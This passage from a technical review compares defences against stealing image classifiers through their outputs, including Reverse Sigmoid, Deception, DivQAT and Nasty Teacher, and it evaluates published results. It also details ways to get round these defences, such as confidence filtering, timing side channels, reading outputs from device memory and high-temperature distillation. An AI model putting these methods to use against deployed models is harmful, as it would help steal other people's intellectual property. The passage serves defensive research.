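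They say MAD does worse because its altered answers resemble the true ones. When they turned MAD up until the victim's accuracy fell to zero, copies of the digit and flower classifiers still reached close to 50%. At the same victim accuracy on the digit classifier, Adaptive Misinformation moved the output distribution further than MAD did. They conclude that its false answers reveal nothing about the true ones. This measurement doesn't establish that, because the output of a network trained to avoid the correct class still depends on that class. An attacker who knew about the training could treat an unusually low probability as a clue.

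Ignoring the probabilities and using only the top class did not help the KnockoffNets attacker, because the top class was false too. It sometimes helped in the JBDA attack, which Kariyappa and Qureshi started from 150 genuine images and ran for six rounds. When the JBDA attacker used only the top class, Adaptive Misinformation did as well as MAD or slightly better. JBDA made worse copies than KnockoffNets.

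An attacker who knows the defence can also discard every answer whose top probability is below τ and train on the rest, because the victim's own answers are always above τ. Kariyappa and Qureshi argue that few of the attacker's queries would survive this filter, so the attack would need many more of them, and that the owner could ban a customer who keeps sending unfamiliar images. They also suggest flattening the victim's probabilities or sharpening the false ones until their confidence levels match. Flattening would alter the answers to honest customers, which the defence otherwise leaves unchanged.

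### Attackers with familiar images

The defence depends on attackers sending unfamiliar images. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (Atli, Szyller and colleagues, 2019) tested how well detectors pick out ImageNet queries sent to five classifiers. When set to let 95% of honest queries through, the plain confidence threshold, without outlier exposure, caught 77% of the attack queries to a traffic-sign classifier, 39% of those to a bird classifier, 33% for CIFAR-10 and only 13% for a classifier of 256 everyday objects.

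Atli and colleagues trained their own detector, a separate network, to distinguish the victim's data from ImageNet. It caught 99% of the attack queries for traffic signs and 96% for CIFAR-10. For everyday objects, where 42% of the classes are also in ImageNet, it caught 63% and wrongly flagged 44% of the honest queries. They argue that any such detector could only guess if the attacker's images came from the same source as the victim's. They consider this attacker realistic, since public datasets, search engines and data vendors supply unlabelled images for almost any task. A later defence, *MISLEADER* (2025), drops the assumption that attack queries are out-of-distribution.

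The GRAD² experiments test this directly, because Mazeika and colleagues ran Adaptive Misinformation against attackers with related and less related images. They report that GRAD²'s lead over Adaptive Misinformation was larger when the images were related, but this is true in only 11 of the 17 comparisons their results allow.

The pattern is clearer in the comparisons that limit the victim's error. That error depends on τ and not on the attacker's queries, so a given limit means the same defended victim for both attackers. Under a limit on the L1 distance, the defended victim can differ, because Mazeika and colleagues averaged the distance over the attacker's queries. If the detector misses related images, the owner can raise τ until the average is the same again. The table shows how many percentage points Adaptive Misinformation added to the stolen model's error, compared with no defence.

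| Victim | Rise in victim's error | Related images | Less related images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1 point | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 points | 2.9 | 4.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 points | 7.3 | 11.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1 point | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2 points | 5.1 | 6.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 5 points | 11.1 | 15.7 |
| Birds | 1 point | 13.5 | 23.4 |
| Birds | 2 points | 18.3 | 29.3 |

Adaptive Misinformation was less effective against related images than unrelated ones in every comparison. The detector doesn't account for all of the difference, since GRAD², which has no detector, was also less effective against related images on CIFAR-100 and the bird dataset. On CIFAR-10, however, GRAD² was at least as effective against related images, while Adaptive Misinformation lost between a quarter and almost half of its effect.

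The 2023 tests by Khaled and colleagues are consistent with this. With a one-point rise in the victim's error, Adaptive Misinformation added 1.9 points to the stolen model's error on CIFAR-10 and 2.9 on CIFAR-100, when the attacker queried each victim with images from the other CIFAR set. On the bird images, where the attacker used general photographs, it added 27.8 points and beat all the other defences, including Deception. Khaled and colleagues treat images from one CIFAR set as familiar to a model trained on the other, but this is a matter of judgement, and Mazeika and colleagues use the same pairs as their less related case.

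### Honest users with unusual images

Khaled and colleagues mainly criticise the detector for also flagging honest queries. This can happen often when honest and attack images are similar. In tests by Hendrycks and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 classifier had to flag 28.0% of its own test images to catch 95% of CIFAR-100 images, even after outlier exposure. A CIFAR-100 classifier had to flag 62.1% of its own to catch 95% of CIFAR-10 images, so at that setting most honest customers' queries would get a false answer. An owner who can't accept this has to lower the threshold and let more of the attack through.

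A false alarm raises the victim's error only if the victim's own answer was right. If the detector flags 3% of honest queries and the victim would have got two thirds of them right, its error rises by up to 2 percentage points. Low-confidence answers are wrong more often than others, which limits this increase.

However, the error on the test set probably understates the problem, because test images usually come from the same source as the training images, while customers' pictures are more varied. A traffic-sign classifier trained on clear photographs may have low confidence in its answer for a sign half covered in snow, even though that answer may well be right. The defence replaces it with the output of a network trained to be wrong, and nothing marks that output as false. Kariyappa and Qureshi accept that their defence is unsuitable for applications that rely on the confidence scores.

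### The cost of a second network

Each query needs one forward pass through the victim and one through the misinformation network, but no gradient computation. Kariyappa and Qureshi put the total computation at less than twice that of an undefended model. On a data-centre graphics processor, Khaled and colleagues measured 0.14 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 query, compared with 0.10 without a defence and 58 with MAD. Energy use for the whole set of queries rose from 0.13 to 0.21 watt-hours. A small processor that has to run the two networks in sequence could take close to twice as long as it would for an undefended model.

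The device could save time by running the misinformation network only when the victim's confidence is below the threshold. Legitimate queries would then need almost no extra computation. But flagged queries would take longer, and an attacker who measured response times could tell which answers were false.

Memory is harder to save. Quantizing a victim with 10 million weights to 8 bits shrinks it from 40 megabytes to 10. A misinformation network of the same size, also at 8 bits, brings the total to 20 megabytes, so the defence uses up a third of the memory that quantization saved. This still takes less memory than MAD or GRAD², whose surrogate has to stay in floating point. The misinformation network could also be smaller than the victim, since it doesn't have to be accurate.

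Khaled and colleagues left Adaptive Misinformation out of their tests on quantized networks because it needs this second model. It is therefore unknown how well the threshold works on an 8-bit victim, though the owner could set τ after quantization to allow for any shift in confidence. Kariyappa and Qureshi's reply about filtering is also weaker when the attacker has the device, because queries are free and, if the device works offline, the owner can't see them or ban anyone. The attacker can send millions of images and keep only the confident answers.

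## Reverse Sigmoid and Deception: fixed formulas applied to the outputs

Reverse Sigmoid and Deception apply a fixed formula to each of the victim model's output probabilities and return the result. They use nothing but these probabilities, so they need no training and very little computation, whereas MAD, GRAD² and Adaptive Misinformation all run a second network alongside the victim. Reverse Sigmoid and Deception don't distinguish attackers from honest customers, so both groups get distorted answers.

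### Deriving Reverse Sigmoid

Lee, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations*, derived Reverse Sigmoid by supposing that the attacker already has a perfect copy. They looked for altered probabilities that would make this copy seem as wrong as possible, so that further training would spoil it. The copy's loss is

L = −Σ ỹᵢ log yᵢ

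where ỹᵢ is the probability the defender returns for class i and yᵢ is the victim's own output, which the perfect copy reproduces. The factor −log yᵢ is 0.11 for a class at 0.90 and 3.91 for a class at 0.02, so moving probability from likely classes to unlikely ones raises the loss. If the noise can change each value by at most β/2, the loss is highest when the top class loses β/2 and the unlikely classes gain β/2.

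Applying the full amount every time would give customers nearly the same numbers for every picture with the same top class. Lee and colleagues wanted the probabilities to keep some meaning, so they chose noise that approaches these limits only when a probability is close to 0 or 1:

r(y) = β (s(γ s⁻¹(y)) − ½)

Here s is the sigmoid, s(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Its inverse, s⁻¹(y) = ln(y / (1 − y)), turns a probability back into an unbounded number. The formula applies the inverse to a probability, multiplies the result by γ and applies the sigmoid again. Subtracting a half makes the noise positive for probabilities above one half and negative for those below, and β sets its size. The defender subtracts the noise from each probability, then divides by the total so that the results add up to 1 again.

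For the cat photograph, with β = 0.3 and γ = 0.2, the steps are:

| Step | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim's probability | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Inverse sigmoid | 2.20 | −2.44 | −3.89 |
| Multiply by 0.2 | 0.44 | −0.49 | −0.78 |
| Sigmoid | 0.608 | 0.380 | 0.315 |
| Subtract ½, multiply by 0.3 | 0.032 | −0.036 | −0.056 |
| Probability minus noise | 0.868 | 0.116 | 0.076 |
| Divide by the total, 1.059 | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

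The L1 distance is 0.08 + 0.03 + 0.05 = 0.16. A perfect copy would have a loss of 0.38 on the victim's answer and 0.64 on the altered one, so training on the altered answer makes the copy's outputs less like the victim's.

### Two inputs with the same output

The formula is hard to invert, even for an attacker who knows β and γ, because results near either end of the curve can come from two different probabilities. With the settings above, a class with zero probability gets 0.15 before the final division. As the true probability rises, the result falls to about 0.074 at 1.3%, climbs to a peak at 98.7%, and then drops to 0.85 at 100%.

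This can make two quite different answers look alike. Suppose that for another photograph the victim returns 0.97 for cat, 0.00001 for dog and 0.03 for truck. Reverse Sigmoid turns this into (0.819, 0.109, 0.071), and it turns the first photograph's (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) into the same three numbers. The attacker can't tell from these numbers that the victim rated dog above truck for the first photograph and truck above dog for the second.

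With K classes, one answer can have up to 2^K possible combinations of original probabilities, and Lee and colleagues conclude that picking the right one is impractical. However, the bends cover only the ends of the scale, so a result in the middle has only one possible original value. The attacker can also learn something from an answer without recovering every probability exactly.

### Distortion grows with the number of classes

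The noise adds as much as β/2 to each unlikely class before the final division. A network with three classes has two unlikely classes per answer, but one with 100 classes has 99, so the division shrinks the top class's probability much more. The same β and γ can therefore change one network's outputs slightly and another's drastically. In the table, the victim gives its top class 99% and splits the remaining 1% evenly among the others.

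| Number of classes | Top probability returned | L1 distance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 1.82 |

The returned confidence can also fall as the model's original confidence rises. With ten classes, an original confidence of 99% becomes 53%, while 99.9% becomes 48%. A customer who ranks these predictions by returned confidence would rank the more certain one lower.

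The noise preserves any top class that has more than half of the probability, as long as β is below 1 and γ is no greater than 1. Under these conditions it never moves a value across one half, so the majority class stays above one half before the final division and all the others stay below it. The top class can change only when no class has a majority. With 100 classes, for example, a top class at 10% ends up below a class to which the victim model gave almost no probability.

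An owner can try Reverse Sigmoid without writing the formula by using the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a Python library of such defences. Its *art.defences.postprocessor* module applies the formula to finished predictions. With ten classes, the default settings of β = 1.0 and γ = 0.1 would cut the 99% answer to 37%, so the owner should adjust them to the network first.

### Tests of Reverse Sigmoid on six data sets

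Lee and colleagues tested the defence on five image datasets and one dataset of film reviews. They trained each image classifier on two thirds of the usual training data and gave the attacker unlabelled images from the remaining third. The attacker's queries therefore came from the same source as the victim's data, which is when Adaptive Misinformation has the least evidence for detecting an attack. The attacker could make 19,200 queries.

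For each defence, the team searched for settings that kept the victim's outputs close to the originals while reducing the stolen copy's accuracy by at least 20%. They measured how often the copy's top class matched the unprotected victim's. The table gives the percentage of inputs on which the two disagreed.

| Data set | Victim's error, undefended | Victim's error, defended | Disagreement, undefended | Disagreement, defended |
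|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1 | 1 | 7 | 32 |
| Clothing | 13 | 13 | 5 | 30 |
| CIFAR-10 | 25 | 27 | 18 | 60 |
| CIFAR-100 | 57 | 57 | 52 | 98 |
| STL-10 (general photographs) | 49 | 49 | 38 | 63 |
| Film reviews | 19 | 19 | 16 | 40 |

These are large effects for a victim that loses almost no accuracy. On CIFAR-100 the copy did little better than guessing. The film-review classifier has only two classes, so random guesses would disagree with it on half of the reviews. But several of the victims were inaccurate even without the defence. The CIFAR-100 victim was wrong more often than right, so few attackers would want to copy it.

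On CIFAR-10, the defence also changed the victim's top class on 15% of the test images, although the victim's error rose by only two percentage points. Most of the changes must have replaced one wrong answer with another or offset each other, with as many errors corrected as introduced.

With ten classes, the average change per class cannot exceed 0.2, because the L1 distance cannot exceed 2. Lee and colleagues nevertheless present the distortion as modest because this average was below 0.2 in most of their tests. Multiplying their averages by the number of classes gives an L1 distance of about 1.7 for the digits, 1.6 for clothing and STL-10, 0.8 for the film reviews, and between 1.5 and 2 for CIFAR-100. Their figure for CIFAR-10, 0.48 per class, must be a mistake, since it would imply a distance of 4.8. These distances justify the cross under "Low perturbation" in the published table, at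 least at the settings behind these results.

They also compared Reverse Sigmoid with random noise that leaves the order of the classes unchanged. Reverse Sigmoid produced worse copies on all six data sets, and the noise had no effect on the clothing data. The gap was smallest on CIFAR-10, where the noise raised disagreement to 54% without changing any top class. An owner who cares most about preserving the victim's labels might reasonably prefer the noise there.

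The defence worked better when the victim was more accurate. Among four CIFAR-10 victims, the most accurate (75%) yielded a copy with 36% accuracy, while one with 70% accuracy yielded a copy with 50%. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the defence adding more noise to confident answers, and they point out that accurate networks are the ones most worth protecting. The two least accurate victims (36% and 24%) provide less evidence about the defence because a copy of them had little accuracy to lose.

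The perturbation usually leaves the top class unchanged, so an attacker can always discard the probabilities and train on the labels. Lee and colleagues aimed to make this the attacker's best option. On CIFAR-10, an attacker using only labels needed 19,200 queries to match a copy made with 4,800 queries and unaltered probabilities. This fourfold increase only delays the attacker unless queries are expensive.

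### Deception's confidence switch

Five years after Reverse Sigmoid, Khaled and colleagues proposed Deception as a way to get similar protection with less distortion. Khaled and colleagues describe it as inspired by both Reverse Sigmoid and Adaptive Misinformation. From Reverse Sigmoid it takes the noise r(y), and from Adaptive Misinformation a confidence threshold τ. It multiplies the noise by a switch, c, before subtracting it:

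ỹᵢ = (yᵢ − c · r(yᵢ)) / total

The printed formula for the switch works out as

c = 1 / (1 + e^(−ν(y_max − τ)))

where y_max is again the victim's highest probability and ν sets the steepness. With a large ν, c is close to 1 when y_max is above the threshold and close to 0 when it is below. The formula therefore adds noise to confident answers and leaves uncertain ones alone. The explanation in the same 2023 paper is the other way round: it has the noise going to uncertain answers.

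The cat and fox pictures from the Adaptive Misinformation example show the difference. The threshold is again 0.7, with β = 0.3 and γ = 0.2 as before.

| Picture | Victim's answer | Deception as printed | Deception as explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) | (0.82, 0.11, 0.07) | (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) |
| Fox | (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) | (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) | (0.48, 0.30, 0.21) |

Deception's formula as printed gives the cat the same probabilities as Reverse Sigmoid would and leaves the fox's unchanged, whereas the method as explained leaves the cat's unchanged and alters the fox's by an L1 distance of only 0.03.

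The explanation makes more sense as a way to find attackers, since noise on uncertain answers would mainly affect them. But Reverse Sigmoid's noise is poorly suited to this because it is weakest when the victim model's output is uncertain. The owner would have to raise β a lot to harm the copy, and noise that strong could change the top class when no class has a majority.

The printed version protects the victim's labels better, because it should not change which class ranks first when β is below 1 and the threshold is at least one half. But it causes more problems for customers who use the confidence scores. Suppose a ten-class network splits the remaining probability evenly among the classes below the top one. With the settings above, a top score of 99% becomes 53% and one of 71% becomes 49%, while one of 69% is below the threshold and stays at 69%. A program that acts only on scores above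 60% would then reject the victim's most certain answers and accept the one at 69%.

Anyone implementing Deception has to decide which way the switch should turn, and the choice determines whose answers the defence distorts.

### Deception's full-precision results

In 2023, Khaled and colleagues compared Deception with the four earlier defences on five full-precision victims. The attacker used KnockoffNets with 50,000 queries. The team varied β between 0 and 1.5 and reported the highest error they could cause in the stolen model while keeping the L1 distance to at most 0.9 and the rise in the victim's error to at most 1, 2 or 5 percentage points.

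The table gives the stolen model's error, in per cent. "Best rival" is the best of MAD, GRAD² and Adaptive Misinformation (AM). Reverse Sigmoid has one column because its results were the same under all three limits on the victim's error.

| Victim | Undefended | Reverse Sigmoid | Deception, +1 point | Best rival, +1 point | Deception, +5 points | Best rival, +5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
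| CIFAR-10 | 18.03 | 19.22 | 21.87 | 21.56 (GRAD²) | 23.78 | 27.25 (GRAD²) |
| CIFAR-100 | 56.89 | 64.20 | 70.31 | 60.77 (GRAD²) | 70.31 | 65.87 (AM) |
| Traffic signs | 30.92 | 51.07 | 59.73 | 58.29 (AM) | 59.73 | 58.29 (AM) |
| House numbers | 7.18 | 14.23 | 21.69 | 14.84 (MAD) | 21.69 | 23.52 (MAD) |
| Birds | 61.14 | 83.80 | 85.62 | 88.92 (AM) | 85.62 | 88.92 (AM) |

The published headings for traffic signs and house numbers were probably swapped, so the rows here correct them. The later DivQAT tests support this correction. In those tests, Khaled and colleagues found that models stolen from undefended full-precision victims had an error of 9.22% on house numbers and 43.90% on traffic signs, so house numbers were again much easier to copy.

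When defences were allowed to add one point to the victim's error, Deception did best on four of the five victims. Its lead was wide on CIFAR-100 and house numbers, but only 1.4 points on traffic signs and 0.3 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 difference is so small that it could easily come from chance in training. On the bird images, Deception trailed Adaptive Misinformation by 3.3 points.

With an error limit of five points, Deception also lost on CIFAR-10 and house numbers. MAD, GRAD² and Adaptive Misinformation all beat it on CIFAR-10, but only MAD did on house numbers (which the published table labels as traffic signs). Deception did not keep up because of the L1 limit. On four victim models it reached the best result that limit permitted with less than one point of error, so raising the error limit did not help. MAD and GRAD² kept improving as the error limit rose. Deception best suits an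 owner who cares more about correct labels than accurate confidence scores, but one who can tolerate more wrong labels may do better with MAD or GRAD² if the hardware can run them.

Deception beat Reverse Sigmoid on every victim under the same L1 limit of 0.9, by 1.8 to 8.7 points. This is the best evidence that the switch helps, because the two defences otherwise use the same noise. But the limit is generous, since it lets the defender move an average of 45% of the probability to other classes. Even so, the CIFAR-10 copy classified about 78% of the test images correctly when the victim could lose one point of accuracy.

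The results don't settle whether the switch worked in the direction the printed formula gives. The victim's error rose only slightly on four victims, which fits the printed formula, since it leaves unchanged the answers whose top class the noise could alter. On CIFAR-10, however, the victim's error increased by between one and two points in Deception's best result. With a steep switch, a threshold of at least one half and β below 1, the printed formula shouldn't have raised the error at all.

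Khaled and colleagues also varied the number of queries from 10,000 to 50,000 on the house-number victim. Deception's advantage over the other defences was largest when the attacker had few queries. They read this as a sign that Deception slows the attacker down.

### Why a formula suits a quantized network

Reverse Sigmoid and Deception work from the output probabilities, which an 8-bit classifier produces like any other. They need no gradients and no memory for another set of weights, and the owner can add either one after PTQ or QAT without retraining the network. Khaled and colleagues therefore tested only these two earlier defences on quantized victims.

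The computation is tiny. The middle part of the noise formula simplifies to

s(γ s⁻¹(y)) = y^γ / (y^γ + (1 − y)^γ)

so the device computes two powers per class, plus a few additions and divisions. A ten-class network needs twenty powers per query, while the network itself typically performs millions of multiplications. In the 2023 tests on a graphics processor, both defences added less than 0.1 milliseconds per query.

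A very simple chip could avoid computing even the powers by using a lookup table. If it stores each output probability as an 8-bit integer, the owner can calculate the noise for all 256 possible values in advance. At 32 bits per entry, the table takes one kilobyte. The chip looks up the noise for each class, subtracts it from the probability and divides the results by their total. Deception needs one more comparison, to check the highest probability against the threshold.

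Rounding affects the noise because the formula is most sensitive to probabilities near 0. In the second cat photograph, 8-bit rounding would turn the dog's probability of 0.00001 into exactly 0, which would raise its value before the final division from 0.123 to 0.15. Quantization can also shift the victim's confidence, which can change the share of answers above Deception's threshold. The owner should therefore choose β, γ and τ on the quantized network rather than reuse the values from the full-precision one.

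A formula that runs after the network is also easy to separate from it. An attacker who queries the model through an API sees only the altered probabilities, but one who owns the device and manages to read the network's output from memory before the formula is applied gets the true probabilities and bypasses the defence.

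## DivQAT: a defence built into quantization-aware training

In DivQAT (Divergence-Based Quantization Aware Training), Khaled and colleagues alter quantization-aware training (QAT) so that the 8-bit network learns to give different probabilities from the full-precision network it came from, while still ranking the right class first. The defence changes the network's weights instead of its finished outputs, so an attacker who reads the device's memory finds no unaltered probabilities.

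### The training procedure

The owner first trains an ordinary full-precision network. In the DivQAT tests this was a ResNet-18, a widely used type of image classifier, and training took 50 passes through the data. The owner then starts a quantized network from the trained weights and trains it further on the same images. Each training step has four parts:

1. The quantized network classifies a batch of images, with the rounding simulated as in ordinary QAT.
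2. The original network classifies the same batch.
3. The training program compares the quantized network's probabilities with the true labels, using cross-entropy, and with the original's probabilities, using the KL divergence.
4. It adjusts the quantized network's weights to lower the cross-entropy and raise the KL divergence. The original network stays as it is.

For one image, the loss is

L = −log q_y − α Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ / pᵢ)

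where qᵢ is the quantized network's probability for class i, pᵢ is the original's, and y is the correct class. The sum is the KL divergence of the quantized output from the original one, and α sets how much it counts. With α at zero, this is ordinary QAT.

The minus sign before α is unusual because it makes training maximise the KL divergence. Distillation and the MAZE attack train one network to imitate another by minimising a KL divergence. Khaled and colleagues reason that maximising it should make the two networks' outputs differ more, and that an attacker will learn less from the resulting probabilities.

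Training needs the original network in memory and one extra forward pass per batch. The owner already has the original, since QAT starts from it. The device needs only the quantized network. This network has the same layers and number of weights as one from ordinary QAT, so it should run at the same speed, although the paper doesn't measure this.

DivQAT is harder to adjust than Deception, whose β an owner can change in a line of code. Changing DivQAT's α means retraining the network and sending new weights to every device.

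### The loss on one photograph

Suppose the original network, given the cat photograph, outputs probabilities of 0.90 for cat, 0.08 for dog and 0.02 for truck. If the quantized network outputs the same probabilities, the KL divergence is zero and the loss is just the cross-entropy, −ln 0.90 = 0.105.

A softer answer, (0.70, 0.25, 0.05), has a KL divergence of

0.70 ln(0.70/0.90) + 0.25 ln(0.25/0.08) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.02) = 0.155

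but its cross-entropy rises to 0.357. The divergence makes up for this only if α exceeds (0.357 − 0.105) / 0.155, or about 1.6. The table compares these two answers with three others.

| Quantized network's answer | Cross-entropy | KL divergence | Loss, α = 0.5 | Loss, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy: (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) | 0.105 | 0 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| Softer: (0.70, 0.25, 0.05) | 0.357 | 0.155 | 0.279 | 0.202 |
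| Sharper: (0.99, 0.007, 0.003) | 0.010 | 0.072 | −0.026 | −0.062 |
| Dog and truck swapped: (0.90, 0.02, 0.08) | 0.105 | 0.083 | 0.064 | 0.022 |
| Wrong: (0.20, 0.05, 0.75) | 1.609 | 2.394 | 0.412 | −0.785 |

The sharper answer has a lower loss than the copy at any α. Ordinary QAT already pushes the network towards it, because cross-entropy falls as the correct class gains probability, and DivQAT strengthens that push. So the divergence can come from overconfidence. A nearly certain answer hinders copying because it gives the attacker little information beyond the label, but it also gives a misleading confidence score to customers who rely on it.

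Swapping the probabilities of "dog" and "truck" also lowers the loss at any positive α. This is closer to what a defender wants, since the customer sees the same confidence in "cat" and the attacker's model learns a false resemblance between cats and trucks.

Once α exceeds about 0.69, the wrong answer has the lowest loss of the five. The softer answer has a lower loss than the copy only at a much higher α. These thresholds are for a single image, and a real network has to fit thousands with shared weights, so they can't be used directly to set α. But they show why α can't be large if the victim is to stay accurate.

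The KL term has no fixed upper limit. For a given output of the original network, it is largest when the quantized network puts all the probability on the original's least likely class. In the example, that class has probability 0.02, so the maximum is ln(1/0.02), or about 3.9. With a probability of one in a million, the maximum would be 13.8, and it keeps growing as the smallest probability approaches zero. An α that has a mild effect with one original network can therefore be far too large for a more confident one.

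The original's confidence also affects whether the answers sharpen or soften. Suppose the original is almost certain of the cat and gives the dog and the truck one chance in a million each. Sharpening now gains almost nothing. Softening the answer to (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) produces a KL divergence of about 1.0 and raises cross-entropy by 0.105, so it lowers the loss when α exceeds about 0.10. Networks are usually very confident about images they have trained on, so this case may be more common during training.

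All of this follows from the formula, not from measurements of DivQAT's networks. A calibration test would show which effect was stronger. A network is well calibrated if, for example, about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. Khaled and colleagues report no measure of calibration. They report the L1 distance from an ordinary QAT network, but this distance is the same for a rise in confidence as for an equal fall. The direction matters for the self-driving car that acts only above a confidence threshold, because an underconfident network would make it hold back too often, while an overconfident one would make it act on answers that were too uncertain.

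### Raising α, and the limits of the method

Khaled and colleagues trained several networks with different values of α and extracted each one with four types of attacker network. As α rose, the errors of both the victim and the stolen model rose, and at high values the two networks also disagreed more often. The owner therefore gives up some of the victim's accuracy to make the stolen model less accurate, and the victim can lose more accuracy than the stolen model does, as happened at the setting reported for CIFAR-10.

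The KL divergence between the original and the quantized network grew with α, which the DivQAT paper presents as proof of the idea behind the method. But the training maximises this divergence, so the measurement mainly confirms that the optimisation worked. It doesn't establish that the divergence, rather than the victim's lower accuracy, is what harms the copy. A less accurate victim gives an attacker worse training data whatever the cause, and the ablation doesn't include an ordinary QAT network with an equally high error for comparison.

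The paper states two limits. DivQAT works by changing probabilities, so it may not help against an attacker who uses only the top class. The experiments also cover only convolutional image classifiers, so its effect on language models and other tasks is unknown.

### Nasty Teacher

The idea of training a network to diverge from a normal one is older than DivQAT. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Undistillable*, proposed it as a defence against distillation, in which the victim is the "teacher" and the copy is the "student". They called the protected network a Nasty Teacher. The owner trains a normal network, freezes it, and trains a second one of the same type with the loss

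L = cross-entropy − ω τ² KL(nasty ‖ normal)

where ω is a weight like α and τ is a temperature, which softens both networks' outputs before the comparison. Apart from the temperature, this is DivQAT's loss.

Applying a temperature of τ is equivalent to raising every probability to the power 1/τ and dividing each result by their sum. At a temperature of 4, the answer (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) becomes (0.52, 0.28, 0.20), so the unlikely classes count for much more. Swapping the dog and truck probabilities gives a KL divergence of 0.083 without a temperature and 0.46 at a temperature of 4, after multiplying by τ² as the formula requires. The Nasty Teacher loss therefore rewards scrambling the unlikely classes much more, and this scrambling does not reduce accuracy. DivQAT has no temperature, so it has to change the larger probabilities to achieve the same divergence.

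Ma and colleagues used a temperature of 4 for CIFAR-10 and 20 for CIFAR-100. The table gives the percentage accuracy of two small students on CIFAR-100 when they learned from the labels alone and when they also learned from a ResNet-18 teacher. The normal teacher was 77.44% accurate and the nasty one 77.42%.

| Student | Labels alone | With normal teacher | With nasty teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShuffleNetV2 | 71.17 | 74.24 | 64.49 |
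| MobileNetV2 | 69.12 | 73.11 | 3.45 |

Larger students lost less accuracy. For example, a ResNet-18 fell from 77.44% to 74.81%. The nasty teachers themselves lost more accuracy in other tests, up to 2.6 points on a harder dataset with 200 classes.

Ma and colleagues found that the normal network's softened outputs on CIFAR-10 had a single peak, while the nasty network's had several. A picture of one animal might produce a high value for both "bird" and "dog". They suggest that students learn these false peaks as if they were real resemblances. The nasty network's internal features, the values just before its last layer, stayed much like the normal network's, so they concluded that the training mainly changes the last layer. If DivQAT works the same way, its protection is concentrated in a small part of the network's weights.

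The setting was easier for the attacker than in the DivQAT tests, because students had the victim's own training images and the true labels, while the KnockoffNets attacker has neither. But Ma and colleagues also tried an attack that generates its own images. With that attack, the copy of a nasty CIFAR-10 network reached 86.15% accuracy, compared with 92.49% for the copy of a normal network.

The order of the two networks in the KL divergence matters. DivQAT puts the quantized network first, just as Ma and colleagues put the nasty network first in the Nasty Teacher loss. *Towards Undistillable Models by Minimizing Conditional Mutual Information* (Ye, Mohajer Hamidi and Yang, 2025) describes that loss with the normal network first. In that order, the divergence for even a single answer grows without limit as the nasty network's probability for any class approaches zero. A network could then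 keep lowering its loss indefinitely by becoming more certain of the correct class. Accidentally swapping the two arguments when implementing DivQAT would therefore produce a defence that strongly encourages overconfidence.

### Students that learn from nasty teachers

Kundu, Sun and colleagues (2021) published the first reply the same year, in *Analyzing the Confidentiality of Undistillable Teachers in Knowledge Distillation*. They proposed a "skeptical student" with an extra classifier attached partway through the network. Only that classifier learned from the teacher's answers. The final classifier learned from the true labels and also taught another extra classifier lower down.

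On CIFAR-100, a MobileNetV2 that learned from a nasty ResNet-18 in the usual way reached 7.13% accuracy. A skeptical one reached 66.62%, below the 69.24% the same network reached without a teacher. Across 12 pairings of teacher and student, the skeptical student outperformed the same network without a teacher in six, once by only 0.01 percentage points. The skeptical students mostly avoided the harm, but that doesn't mean they extracted anything useful from their teachers.

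*Distilling the Undistillable* (Jandial, Khasbage and colleagues, 2022) describes two attacks that did extract useful information from a nasty teacher. The simpler one softens the teacher's answers with a very high temperature. At a temperature of 50, the answer (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) becomes about (0.35, 0.33, 0.32). This lowers false peaks almost to the level of the other classes and raises the classes that the teacher had pushed close to zero. The attack then mixes in the true label to restore a clear top class.

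The second attack uses the defence's own method against it. The attacker trains a new network to be accurate and to diverge from the nasty teacher, then trains another to diverge from that new network, and averages their outputs. Each network has different false peaks, so the average keeps mainly what the networks have in common. On CIFAR-100, the KL divergence from the normal network was 14.6 for the nasty ResNet-18 and 5.8 for the average.

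Both attacks beat training without a teacher in all 13 pairings that Jandial and colleagues tested. On CIFAR-100, a ShuffleNetV2 reached 71.43% accuracy without a teacher, 63.67% with the nasty teacher, 74.04% with the first attack and 75.23% with the second. The normal teacher had given 74.43%, so the defence no longer gave any protection in this case. However, Jandial and colleagues searched over many settings for each attack, and a real attacker would need labelled images to do the same.

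In a test where the student had the training images but no labels, the high-temperature attack still raised the ShuffleNetV2's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 64.41% to 74.17%. This result bears most directly on extraction, because an attacker who queries a victim with borrowed images has no labels in the victim's classes. However, the images in this test still came from the victim's training data.

Jandial and colleagues also used their second attack to build a stronger defence. An owner can deploy one of the intermediate networks in the sequence, which have more false peaks than the nasty teacher. On CIFAR-10, this cut a ShuffleNetV2 student's accuracy from 79.73% to 73.23%, while the teacher's own accuracy fell from 94.28% to 92.99%. To check whether the teacher's lower accuracy alone explained the student's drop, they ran a control that the α ablation lacks. They stopped an ordinary nasty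 teacher's training early, at 93.02% accuracy, and its student reached 87.81%.

The later *Markov Knowledge Distillation* (Yang and Ye, 2024) sets a harder test for the attacker. It counts a network as distillable only if some student that learns from it beats the same student trained with label smoothing. Label smoothing means training on labels that are slightly less than certain, which often improves accuracy and requires no teacher. The paper's full title calls nasty teachers "fully distillable" by this standard.

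Ye and colleagues applied the same standard to seven distillation methods and six pairs of networks. In every pair, at least one method trained a student that beat the label-smoothing baseline despite the nasty teacher. The margins ranged from 0.1 to 1.5 points, and the smallest are within the variation between training runs. In such cases, an attacker with labelled data would gain little from the theft. The baseline is much less relevant to an attacker without labelled data, whose alternative is having no classifier.

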